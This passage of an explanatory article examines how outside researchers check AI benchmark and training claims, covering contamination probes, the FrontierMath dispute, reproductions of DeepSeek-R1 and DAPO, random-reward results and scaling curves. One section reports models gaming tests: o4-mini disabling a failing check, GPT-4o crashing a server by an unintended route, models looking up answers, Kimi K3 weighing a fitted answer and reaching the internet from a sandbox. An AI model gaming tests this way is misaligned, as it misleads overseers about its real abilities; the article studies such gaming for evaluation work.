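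OpenAI also tested for memorised answers. It used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. GPT-5 had access to the correct fix, so a second model checked that its prompts hadn't revealed too much of it. All three tested models reproduced some fixes from memory. Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced the fix and the numbers of the lines it changed.

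OpenAI's examples are convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the fixes, but OpenAI didn't report how common such cases were. Readers can't tell whether each model had memorized five fixes or 200, or how many points memorization added to its score. The examples also don't show that anyone trained a model on the benchmark itself. A task's ID contains the number of the original pull request on GitHub, so Gemini may have learned the fix there.

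OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The same probe found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

### Old questions and new ones

A model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended, so outsiders can test for contamination by comparing its scores on old and new questions. The test only works if the developer gives the right cutoff date for every stage of training and the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

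Microsoft AI reports 97.0 percent on AIME 2025 and 94.5 percent on AIME 2026. The drop equals three quarters of one question, so it is not evidence that the model had memorised the 2025 paper. The 2026 contest took place in February, after the September 2025 cutoff for Microsoft's web pages. But that cutoff applies to pre-training, and the company could have collected its RL questions later.

Larger drops are harder to interpret. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for dozens of open models, tested under the same settings and averaged over 32 attempts per question. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 scored 53.2 percent on AIME 2024 and 39.0 percent on AIME 2025. DeepSeek released the model in January 2025, a few weeks before the 2025 contest, so its training data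 could have included the 2024 questions but not the 2025 ones. The 14-point drop could mean that the model had memorised some of the 2024 questions, or that the 2025 contest was harder.

Every other model in the table also did worse on the 2025 paper. Either a harder paper or earlier exposure to the 2024 questions could explain this, and nearly all the models were new enough to have seen those questions.

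The control that separates the two explanations is a model that can't have seen either paper. Suppose that one finished training in 2023 and scores 20 percent on the 2024 paper and 12 percent on the 2025 paper. Percentages are awkward to compare between a weak model and a strong one, so it is better to use odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. The control's odds fall from 0.25 to 0.136. If the harder paper reduced the DeepSeek model's odds in the same proportion, they would become

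$$\frac{0.532}{0.468}\times\frac{0.136}{0.25}\approx0.62$$

which corresponds to a score of about 38 percent. The model actually scored 39.0, so the harder paper would explain the whole drop. If the control had instead scored 20 percent on both papers, the 2025 paper would not look harder, and contamination would become the main suspect.

Good controls are hard to find. Models from 2023 solved so few contest problems that their scores could hardly fall. Human contestants are an alternative, but an exam that is harder for people may not be equally hard for a model. With only 30 questions a year, chance can also change scores substantially.

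Researchers can also alter an old question. Suppose a benchmark asks for the sum of the divisors of 360, which is 1,170. If the number is changed to 420, the answer is 1,344, and a model that still answers 1,170 has probably memorised the original. The new question has to be as hard as the original. Changing 360 to 359 would make it much easier, because 359 is prime and has only two divisors. A model that learned the method from a leaked solution would still answer the altered question correctly. Whether that counts as contamination depends on the ability claimed, since the model can solve that kind of question but may be much worse at kinds whose solutions it hasn't seen.

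### Completing half a question

Tu and colleagues also tested directly whether models had memorised the questions. They gave each model the first 80, 60 or 40 percent of a question and had it write the rest and then answer the question. The first two columns below show the share of correct answers when the model was given 80 percent of a maths question. The last column, a control, shows the share of SimpleQA general-knowledge questions that the model completed word for word.

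| Model | MATH-500 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | SimpleQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60.0 | 3.3 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 58.2 | 0.0 | 19.4 |

Alibaba's Qwen models did far better than Llama on MATH-500, an older and widely copied set of questions, but not on SimpleQA. Tu and colleagues conclude that Alibaba's training data probably contained many of the MATH-500 questions. The paper lists the Llama model as "Llama-3-1.8B", which probably means the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

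The contrast with AIME 2025 is weaker evidence than it looks, because even with the complete questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged only 6.6 percent, or about two of the 30. It would probably have scored close to zero without the last fifth of each question, whether or not it had seen the questions in training. On the MATH benchmark, it scored 67.7 percent with complete questions. New questions as hard as those in MATH-500 would be a better comparison.

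The results for shorter openings are more persuasive. Qwen3-14B-Base answered 30.2 percent of MATH-500 correctly from the first 40 percent of each question. It is hard to see how a model could solve that many problems with more than half the text missing unless it remembered them. Given the same share of each question, the 8-billion-parameter version correctly answered three of the 30 questions in AIME 2024 and none in AIME 2025. Those two exams are much closer in difficulty, although three questions is a small number.

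A model with a low result on the probe may still have trained on the questions. Its training data may have included reworded or translated versions, or it may have learned the answers without the exact text. Tu and colleagues therefore treat a high result as good evidence of contamination, but don't treat a low one as proof that a model is uncontaminated.

### Gains that disappear

Contamination can make RL look more effective than it is, because training may bring out answers that the model had already memorised. The way developers measure a gain can also exaggerate it. Tu and colleagues compared 14 published scores for RL-trained models with results from their own runs, and found that eight of the published scores were higher and six were lower. The largest gap was for Open-RS3, a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose developers reported 46.7 percent on AIME 2024. Tu and colleagues measured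 30.9 percent for Open-RS3 and 31.2 percent for its starting model, so they found no gain from RL. DeepScaleR, which had the same starting model, scored 38.5 percent in their runs, which was below the 43.1 percent its developers had reported but still a clear improvement.

Scores can also rise because a model leaves fewer questions unanswered. On a set of factual questions, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model left 2,492 unanswered, and a version trained to reason with RL left 63. On the questions that both models attempted, accuracy was almost the same (17.4 percent before and 17.1 percent after). A simple tally of correct answers would count the second model's extra correct guesses but not its extra mistakes.

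The change from DeepSeek-V3 to R1 was more encouraging. The number of unanswered questions fell from 480 to 81, and accuracy on the shared questions rose from 27.5 to 34.6 percent. Tu and colleagues accept that RL works, but they want developers to give the original model as many attempts as the trained one and to report unanswered questions alongside accuracy.

### Membership inference

Membership inference uses the probabilities that a model assigns to a text to judge whether the text was in its training data. A model usually assigns higher probabilities to a passage it was trained on. But some passages are easy to predict anyway, so it is hard to know what probabilities the model would have assigned without that training.

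One way to check whether a model was trained on a benchmark is to use the order of the questions in the published file. A tester measures the probability the model assigns to the whole file, then does the same for 99 copies with the questions shuffled. If the model wasn't trained on the file and the order is arbitrary, the published version has only a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable of the 100 versions. The test doesn't work if the questions follow a natural order, such as from easy to hard, and it doesn't detect a model that was trained on the questions separately.

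Other versions compare a suspect text with texts the model can't have seen, usually newer ones. A difference in subject or style can then look like evidence that the model was trained on the suspect text. Researchers can measure how often this error occurs with Olmo 3, because its training data is public. For closed models, outsiders usually lack both the training data and the probabilities the model assigns to the text.

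### Reading the transcripts

Exploits often leave traces in the record of what a model did. In late 2025, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to search the records of its past tests, and human reviewers checked the successful cases it found.

| Benchmark | What the model did | Models with confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) | Found the answer or a walkthrough online | GPT-5 (3), o3 (1) |
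| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Read a newer version of the code | o3 (2) |
| SWE-bench Verified (498 tasks) | Passed the tests without a general fix | o4-mini (5) |
| CVE-Bench (15 tasks) | Caused the required effect without using the intended security flaw | Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1, GPT-4o |

In one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server with a specially designed request. Instead, it sent an endless stream of random data, which also made the server stop responding, and the grader accepted this. In a SWE-bench task, o4-mini disabled a failing check without fixing the cause of the failure.

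Programmers routinely look things up, so a model that does so is not necessarily exploiting the test. CAISI objects when a model uses information that would not be available in the situation the test imitates, such as the later fix for a bug that the test presents as new.

The effect on most scores was small. Five of 498 tasks add one percentage point to o4-mini's score. If GPT-5 attempted each Cybench puzzle once, its three cases would add 7.5 points, because the benchmark has only 40 puzzles. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the secret string that solves a Cybench puzzle, and none succeeded.

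CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases. A tester who sees only a model's actions may also miss the reason for them, and companies such as OpenAI show outsiders only a summary of their models' reasoning.

Testers can read the reasoning itself when a model is open-weight. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, an article by LatchBio, which makes biology benchmarks, covers 2,544 attempts by Kimi K3. The model referred to a grader, a reference solution or how the test was made in about 61 percent of them, compared with 28 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 10 to 14 percent for the GPT-5.6 models. In one task, K3 calculated 17.49 but considered reporting 17.45, which fitted the answer it thought the test's designer wanted.

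LatchBio found these references with a keyword search and calls its rates a lower bound, but a keyword search can also produce false positives. One pattern, meant to catch a model shaping its output to suit a grader, matches the phrase "required fields", which a model might use when simply following instructions. Attempts with such references tended to score lower, so there is no sign that the habit raised K3's scores on these tests. LatchBio suspects that other models have similar thoughts but express them less openly.

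When a model gets outside information during a test, the tester may be partly responsible. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over whether K3's behaviour or the tester's configuration was to blame for the model reaching the public internet.

### What developers disclose about overlap

Microsoft AI describes how it removed test questions from its RL data for science, mathematics and contest programming. It removed exact copies, near copies and questions with a similar meaning, much as it removed duplicates from the pre-training data. Finding near copies and similar meanings depends on thresholds, which Microsoft AI doesn't publish for the RL data. It says it tuned the settings to keep as much data as possible while strictly excluding leaked test questions. Those aims conflict, because a strict threshold also removes legitimate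 questions that happen to resemble a test question.

Microsoft AI removed every pull request used in SWE-bench Verified from its pre-training data. Where the report describes this step, it doesn't mention SWE-Bench Pro, the software benchmark in its abstract. Removing the pull requests may not be enough, because the training data also includes the latest version of each file in the repositories. Those files would normally contain the corrected code, unless another filter removed it. A model could learn the answer from them without seeing the bug report.

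Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 lists websites that the company blocked during tests with web access. This is useful because other testers can block the same sites, but it only prevents a model from looking up answers during the test, not from recalling answers it memorised in training.

A more useful disclosure would give the number of test questions the developer found in its training data, and the model's score with and without them. For example, a model might score 80 percent on 500 questions, 100 of which had leaked into its training data. If it got 95 of the leaked questions right, it answered 305 of the other 400 correctly, or about 76 percent. The leak might therefore have added about four points, though the leaked questions may also have been easier. None of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues scored in 2025 adequately disclosed this kind of overlap.

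### Private questions and the FrontierMath dispute

Keeping the questions secret prevents most accidental leaks, but it also stops outsiders from checking the questions for errors, so they have to trust whoever holds them. Secrecy is also incomplete, because testing a closed model requires sending the questions to the company's computers. A lower score on private questions has the same two possible explanations as a drop on new ones, so testers still need to control for difficulty.

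The best-known dispute over a private test concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark that OpenAI commissioned from Epoch AI. Epoch AI introduced it in November 2024 as a collection of original, unpublished problems. The best models at the time solved less than 2 percent of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent, and Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's role around the same time.

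In January 2025, an Epoch AI contractor using the name Meemi complained on the forum LessWrong that many mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Some might have refused to help if they had known. Critics also objected to OpenAI's access to the problems.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that the organisation had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and he thought it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and pointed to the set that Epoch AI was holding back. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test.

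Besiroglu's apology largely concedes that Epoch AI should have told the mathematicians. But outsiders had only a verbal promise that OpenAI would not train on the problems. OpenAI could have kept that promise and still gained an advantage by using the problems to choose similar training tasks, or to pick the version of a model that solved the most problems.

Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and measured about 10 percent, which was lower than the score OpenAI had reported in December. The gap had several innocent explanations, though some readers took it as proof that OpenAI had cheated. OpenAI had probably allowed more computing per problem in December, the two tests used different sets of problems, and the released model was not the one OpenAI had previewed. If OpenAI had trained on the problems, the released model would probably have scored higher.

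Comparing the model's scores on problems OpenAI had seen and on equally hard problems Epoch AI kept back would give much better evidence. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier. If a substantial number of the problems in that tier were kept from OpenAI, the model must have solved nearly all of those too, and memorised solutions could not explain the score.

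## Repeating a published training method

Benchmarks test a finished model, but to test a claim about how the model became good, someone has to train another one. Researchers call four kinds of training "reproduction", and each provides different evidence.

| What outsiders do | What success shows | What failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the original code on the original data | The published files are complete, and the result wasn't a lucky run | Something is missing from the files, or the original result was partly luck |
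| Rebuild the method from its description | The description is sufficient, and the result doesn't depend on one company's code | The method is weaker than claimed, or the description omits something important |
| Test the method on a small model | The method works at that size | The method may need a larger model |
| Continue training from released weights | The released model can still improve | The new training was poor, or the model had little left to gain |

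Outsiders can almost never rerun the training of a leading model, because they lack the data. They can write their own code for the published method, but if the attempt fails, the result is hard to interpret because they don't know which details are missing from the report. A successful attempt can be more convincing than a rerun, which would repeat any bugs in the original code.

### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1

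DeepSeek's January 2025 report, *DeepSeek-R1*, prompted many attempts to reproduce its method. Its central claim was that a base model could learn to reason through RL alone. R1-Zero, which had no fine-tuning on examples, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on AIME 2024 during training. R1, which was trained with alternating stages of fine-tuning and RL, reached 79.8 percent.

DeepSeek gave the GRPO formula, the order of the training stages and the two rewards for R1-Zero, one for a correct answer and one for labeling the reasoning and the answer separately. It also described two failed approaches. But it omitted the values of the settings in the formula and the number of questions used for RL, and it released no training code. Outsiders could download R1 and check its scores, but they couldn't repeat the training.

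Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, a post from the same month, listed what was missing: how DeepSeek had put together its reasoning data, which settings worked best, and how the results depended on compute and data. Hugging Face started a public project to fill these gaps. One result was a 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on 350,000 checked examples of reasoning that R1 had written. The model card, Hugging Face's *OpenR1 Distill 7B*, reports a score of 52.7 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 51.3 percent for the model of the same size that DeepSeek distilled from R1.

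The 1.4-point lead amounts to less than half a question. It is also smaller than the 2.3-point gap between the two scores reported for DeepSeek's model, which got 55.5 percent in DeepSeek's own test and 53.2 percent in Tu and colleagues'. The two models are about equally good, as they should be if the rebuild succeeded. But because R1 wrote the examples, the result confirms DeepSeek's claims about distillation without showing how R1 itself learned to reason.

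*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, tested the RL part. DeepSeek had reported 47 percent on AIME 2024 after applying RL directly to Qwen2.5-32B. The DAPO team started with the same model and plain GRPO, and got only 30 percent, about five questions fewer. They suspected that DeepSeek had left out critical details, and added five changes one after another:

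| Training method | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore rollouts that hit the length limit | 36 |
| + raise the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28 | 38 |
| + penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| + give every token equal weight | 42 |
| + replace questions that all rollouts pass or all fail | 50 |
| DeepSeek's result | 47 |

Plain GRPO gave a failing reward to any answer that hit the length limit, even if the reasoning up to that point was sound. Ignoring those answers added six points. Replacing questions that either all rollouts passed or all failed added eight.

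The whole recipe gained 20 points, or six questions, which is a large improvement. The gains from the smaller changes are less certain, because one point is less than a third of a question and adding the changes in a different order might have given each a different share of the total. DAPO's score of 50 against DeepSeek's 47 also doesn't show that its recipe is better, although it needed only half as many training steps.

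A later version of DeepSeek's paper gives the settings for its 32-billion-parameter run, so readers can now compare the two.

| Setting | DeepSeek | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per question | 16 | 16 |
| Rollouts generated at a time | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Updates from each set of rollouts | 16 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Longest answer, in tokens | 32,768 | 20,480 |
| Weight of the penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model | 0.001 | 0 |
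| Training questions | Mathematics, code and science | 17,000 in mathematics |

The DAPO team used the same batch sizes as DeepSeek, so these probably don't explain the poor result of plain GRPO. The length limit might explain it. DeepSeek's limit was 32,768 tokens, so fewer of its answers would have been cut off, and it may never have had the problem that DAPO's first change fixed. A team can therefore reach the original score with a different method and still not know what the original developer did.

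DeepSeek's later version also gives the number of questions used to train R1 with RL, including 26,000 in mathematics and 22,000 in science. For code, the table lists 17,000 questions including bug fixes, while the text gives 17,000 questions plus 8,000 bug fixes.

Other groups tried the method on small models. Raschka, in *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, describes a team that used 7,000 examples and $42 of computing to improve a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The improved model reportedly beat OpenAI's o1-preview on AIME 2024. Raschka also mentions another team's warning that such gains may not be statistically significant. His description of the model matches Open-RS3. When Tu and colleagues retested Open-RS3, they found no gain.

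### When random rewards raise scores

DAPO, Open-R1 and many similar projects started from Alibaba's Qwen models, which turned out to be a risky choice for testing RL. In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math models improved on mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random, depended only on format or favoured wrong answers (recounted in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, 2026). According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, random rewards raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards.

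Almost three quarters of the gain therefore didn't depend on correct grading. A team that invented a useless reward and tested it only on this model could have reported a 20-point improvement in good faith. But Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

One proposed explanation is the clipping in GRPO. Random rewards raise a token's probability about as often as they lower it, so the changes should cancel out, but clipping can upset this balance. In an example from *DAPO* with the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops the increase. A token at 0.9 would have a ceiling of 1.08, which is above the maximum possible probability. Clipping therefore never limits increases for tokens that the model already strongly favours, and training reinforces the model's existing habits.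 Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in a style that resembles computer code. If that style tends to produce right answers, using it more will raise the score.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the gains came from contamination. When it repeated the experiment, random rewards again clearly helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama 3.1 8B. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 question, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6 percent of the questions, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

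The same paper found that Qwen's base models did much worse with Alibaba's official chat format, so some tests probably underestimate what the models could do before RL. Part of an apparent gain from RL may come from the models getting used to the format.

Contamination alone doesn't explain why the model, if it had memorised the answers, didn't give them before the training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* argues that training with meaningless rewards activates shortcuts to memorised answers, and looks for these shortcuts in the model's layers.

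*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) is more sceptical of the contamination account, noting that earlier work had found contamination only in test sets such as MATH-500. But the largest gains were on MATH-500, so memorisation could still be the cause. The paper suggests that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. *Checking the Checkers* describes a third explanation, that strong models benefit from random rewards whatever their family. On this view, the clipping bias is too small to teach the model anything, and some models other than Qwen also improve.

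An experiment from October 2026 makes it harder to blame Qwen's data alone. *Probe with Participation Trophies* trained a version of OLMo 2 on prompts that contained an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens instead of a problem. Coin tosses decided the rewards. After 500 steps, accuracy on real questions had risen from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, the results were very different. The model could not have learned mathematics from the prompts or the rewards, so the ability must have come from earlier training.

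The disagreement with the earlier OLMo 2 results may be due to the version of the model. The paper compared two saved versions and found that one changed more than the other, even with identical rollouts and rewards.

*Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Whatever the explanation, anyone testing a new RL method can add a run with random rewards, a second family of models, and a benchmark newer than the model. *DAPO* had none of these in its main comparison, which used one Qwen model and a contest held before Alibaba released the model. All the rows in its table started from the same model, so contamination can't have given the later rows an advantage over the earlier ones at the start, but some changes may have been better at bringing out what the model had already learned.

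### From papers to shared software

There are now too many published RL methods for anyone to rebuild them all. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, identified 1,598 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 that proposed a general RL method for language models. Pan searched the history of seven open-source frameworks, the programs that many researchers use to run RL. By October 2026, only 37 of the methods, or 2.3 percent, had appeared in at least one of them.

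The other methods didn't necessarily fail. About 95 percent never came up in the frameworks' public discussions, and framework maintainers declined or redirected proposals for just 12. Each quarterly group of papers had five to seven methods adopted within 180 days, even as the groups grew from 72 papers to 386.

Of the adopted methods that Pan compared, 41 percent had been tested on models with at least 30 billion parameters, against 10 percent of the others. Larger tests may be more convincing, or well-funded teams may find it easier to get attention. The share of papers that published code was the same in both groups, at 44 percent.

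All seven frameworks include DAPO's higher clipping limit, and six can also replace questions that all rollouts pass or all rollouts fail, as DAPO does. But adoption is weaker evidence than reproduction, because a framework can offer a method that nobody outside the original team has publicly shown to work. Pan examined 88 accepted code contributions and found training results in the discussions of only 26.

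In June 2025, one developer of NVIDIA's framework added a published correction to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, saw no gain in experiments, and withdrew it. The correction returned a year later as part of a bug fix.

Companies' reports on large models provide a few more tests. Pan read 13 such reports on open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters, and six named at least one of the most widely adopted methods. MiniMax used several of DAPO's techniques for M1, its 456-billion-parameter model, but dropped the higher clipping limit after trying it. That is useful evidence from a model of this size, though MiniMax had developed its own alternative.

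### What the training improved

A rebuilt method can raise a score without making clear what the model learned. Researchers often investigate this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two tasks, and RL makes a model much better at one but costs it a rare success on the other.

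| | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Task A, one attempt | 10 | 60 |
| Task B, one attempt | 2 | 0 |
| Average, one attempt | 6 | 30 |
| Average, 64 attempts | 86 | 50 |

The trained model is five times as good with one attempt, but the original model does better with 64 because it can sometimes solve both tasks. Research on single-turn questions has found that RL mainly makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already find, although some later work reports new abilities after longer training.

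Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, got a different result for agents, which act over many turns. Their trained models stayed ahead of the originals as the number of attempts grew, but the advantage depended on how many turns the agent had. The table gives pass@8 for Qwen3-4B on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid safely, and DeepCoder-MT, a set of coding tasks.

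| Task | Turns allowed | Before RL (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | A quarter of the maximum | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| FrozenLake | The maximum | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT | A quarter of the maximum | 34.0 | 29.2 |
| DeepCoder-MT | The maximum | 48.3 | 59.0 |

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put the original and trained models in the same situations and compared their next actions. The trained model chose the better action in only 42.8 percent of situations in FrozenLake and 46.8 percent in DeepCoder-MT. When the researchers deliberately inserted a mistake first, those figures rose to 65.7 and 67.3 percent. The trained model also finished more tasks after these mistakes, including 51.3 percent of FrozenLake games, compared with 38.6 percent for the original. RL had mostly taught the model to recover from errors, which takes extra turns.

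Two teams could therefore rebuild the same method correctly and disagree about whether it works, because one gave its agents fewer turns. Zhu and colleagues reduced the problem by varying the turn limit during training. Compared with ordinary RL, this raised pass@8 by an average of 7.5 points when agents had a quarter of the maximum turns. They mainly tested this on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so it may work differently on much larger ones.

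### Predicting a large run from a small one

Most outsiders can afford only small tests, so they need to know how far the results extend. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) proposes a curve for predicting how a model's pass rate $R$ rises with RL compute $C$:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling it approaches as compute grows without limit. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the pass rate rises. A change to a training method can make the model learn faster, raise its ceiling, or both.

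These effects can point in opposite directions. Suppose two methods start at 20 percent and have $B=1$. The fast one has a ceiling of 60 percent and gets halfway from its starting score to its ceiling after 2,000 GPU-hours. The slow one has a ceiling of 70 percent but needs 5,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 2,000 hours, the fast method leads by 40 percent to 34. They draw level at 10,000 hours, and after 50,000 the slow method leads by 65 to 58. Researchers who ran only a small test would pick the wrong method for a long run unless they fitted curves and compared the ceilings.

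The research behind the curve used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). It included a run of 100,000 GPU-hours that closely followed a prediction made from its early results. This is good evidence that a stable RL run can be predictable. But the researchers measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out questions of the same kind as the training questions, so the curve doesn't predict how well the model will do on other work.

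Fitting the curve also takes more data than many small tests provide. The researchers usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours of a run out of the fit. Microsoft's largest RL job, on 4,864 chips, used that many chip-hours in less than 20 minutes.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared this curve with a simpler one, in which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles and never levels off. Both fitted the data almost perfectly. Predictions in mathematics were very reliable up to about twice the compute, but those in coding and planning varied more. If a curve with a ceiling and one without fit equally well, researchers can't tell from the data where the ceiling is. A team with 2,000 GPU-hours might predict the result at 4,000 but would have little basis for choosing between the fast and slow methods above.

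### Building on Kimi K3

Companies with more computing power can start from a large open-weight model. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built SWE-2 by giving Moonshot's Kimi K3 further RL on coding tasks (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026).

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 (%) | SWE-2 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5 | 73.0 | 74.1 |
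| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3 | 92.8 | 89.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5 | 27.3 | 57.9 |

SWE-2 gained 4.5 to 5.8 points on each benchmark. FrontierCode is Cognition's own benchmark, and this version has only 100 tasks, so the gain there amounts to about six tasks. The similar gains on the other three benchmarks make luck unlikely. They show that K3 still had room to improve at coding, even after Moonshot's extensive RL for such work. The large gap to Astra on Terminal-Bench 4 suggests that a model trained this way doesn't match the strongest ones on every kind of task.

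Cognition also trained the model's levels of reasoning effort in a different way. Moonshot had trained separate specialists and merged them, while Cognition trained all levels in a single run with the reward

$$R=S-\lambda_e C$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $C$ is the cost of the rollout, and $\lambda_e$ is a penalty that is larger at lower effort. With a penalty of 0.2 per dollar, a successful rollout that costs $1 earns 0.8 and one that costs $3 earns 0.4. With a penalty of 0.05, they earn 0.95 and 0.85, so the model has less reason to save money.

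The gain can't be attributed to this formula alone, because Cognition also tripled its number of RL environments and improved its graders. It also doesn't show whether Moonshot accurately described how it trained K3. Cognition needed only the finished weights, so SWE-2 would be just as good if Moonshot had described its data or its nine specialists incorrectly. Similarly, Paper Instruments improved GLM-5.3 Flash on all six of its benchmarks and cut the tokens the model generated by 6.5 percent, but these results don't show whether the model's developer described its training accurately.

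Tim Rots wrote an independent implementation of Kimi K3 from the technical report, without using Moonshot's weights. At full size, his model would have 2.778 trillion parameters, 104.1 billion of them active, compared with Moonshot's figures of 2.78 trillion and 104.2 billion. The match confirms that Moonshot's description of the architecture is nearly complete, though Rots had to choose values for nine settings that the report's main table leaves out.

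Rots trained a model with 19.8 million parameters, about 1/140,000 the size of K3. After the model had trained for 3,000 steps on documentation and source code, a program could parse 70 percent of the text the model generated, compared with 82 percent of the training text. Hundreds of automated tests check that the code follows the published equations.

None of this tests whether K3's design is better than another. To test that, Rots would have had to train a second design on the same data and compare the two, preferably at several sizes. The repository also has no program for running RL, its sandbox can't execute code, and the vision component isn't connected to the trained model. Moonshot's claims that K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 and that RL improved its benchmark scores therefore remain untested.

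### Fully open models

Anyone can inspect the data, code and saved checkpoints of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. Researchers can search the training text for a benchmark question, or resume training from an intermediate checkpoint with one thing changed. Qwen's training data isn't public, so people who want to know whether the model saw MATH-500 have to guess by giving it part of a question and seeing whether it completes the rest.

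A full rerun is expensive even for an open model. The largest Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters, and the family's pre-training used at most 5.9 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by the parameters and the tokens ($6ND$) gives at most 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That much computation would take about 790,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation, and cost roughly $1.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Researchers are more likely to repeat a later stage, as the team that re-ran the end of OLMo 2's training did.

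By the same calculation, Olmo 3's pre-training used less than a fifth as much compute as that of Microsoft's MAI-Base-1. MAI-Thinking-1, the finished model built on MAI-Base-1, was still well behind most of its competitors on Terminal-Bench 2.0. NVIDIA's Nemotron models generally score higher than the Olmo models, but NVIDIA has released only part of their training data. For one Nemotron model, the public datasets cover an estimated 8 to 10 trillion of the 25 trillion training tokens.

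This gap limits what researchers can learn about the largest models from experiments on Olmo. When Microsoft compared two data mixtures, the one that eventually performed better didn't pull ahead until about 10 trillion tokens into training. Olmo 3's entire pre-training ended well before that point.

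## Checking claims about models and training that outsiders cannot access

In December 2026, an OpenAI model that nobody outside the company can use disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. Mathematicians can check the proof without the model, so they don't have to trust OpenAI to accept the result. Most claims about unreleased models and company records come without evidence that outsiders can check, so outsiders depend on the few people who have seen the models or records.

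### An exotic sphere and a set of timestamps

The conjecture held that a smooth four-dimensional space with the overall shape of a sphere must also match the ordinary sphere smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function $y=x^3$. It pairs up the points of two number lines continuously in both directions, but the reverse function has a vertical tangent at zero, so that pairing isn't smooth. In symbols, the conjecture was that for every smooth four-dimensional space $M$,

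$$M\simeq S^4\ \Longrightarrow\ M\cong S^4$$

where $S^4$ is the ordinary sphere, $\simeq$ means the same overall shape and $\cong$ means a smooth match. One counterexample is enough to disprove it.

OpenAI published a claimed counterexample to the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A public build report shows that the proof passed Lean's check. Readers still need to confirm that the formal theorem correctly expresses the topological claim and that the proof assumes nothing extra. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) compared the main statement with the conjecture, then searched 327,902 lines of code and found no added axioms and no use of `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

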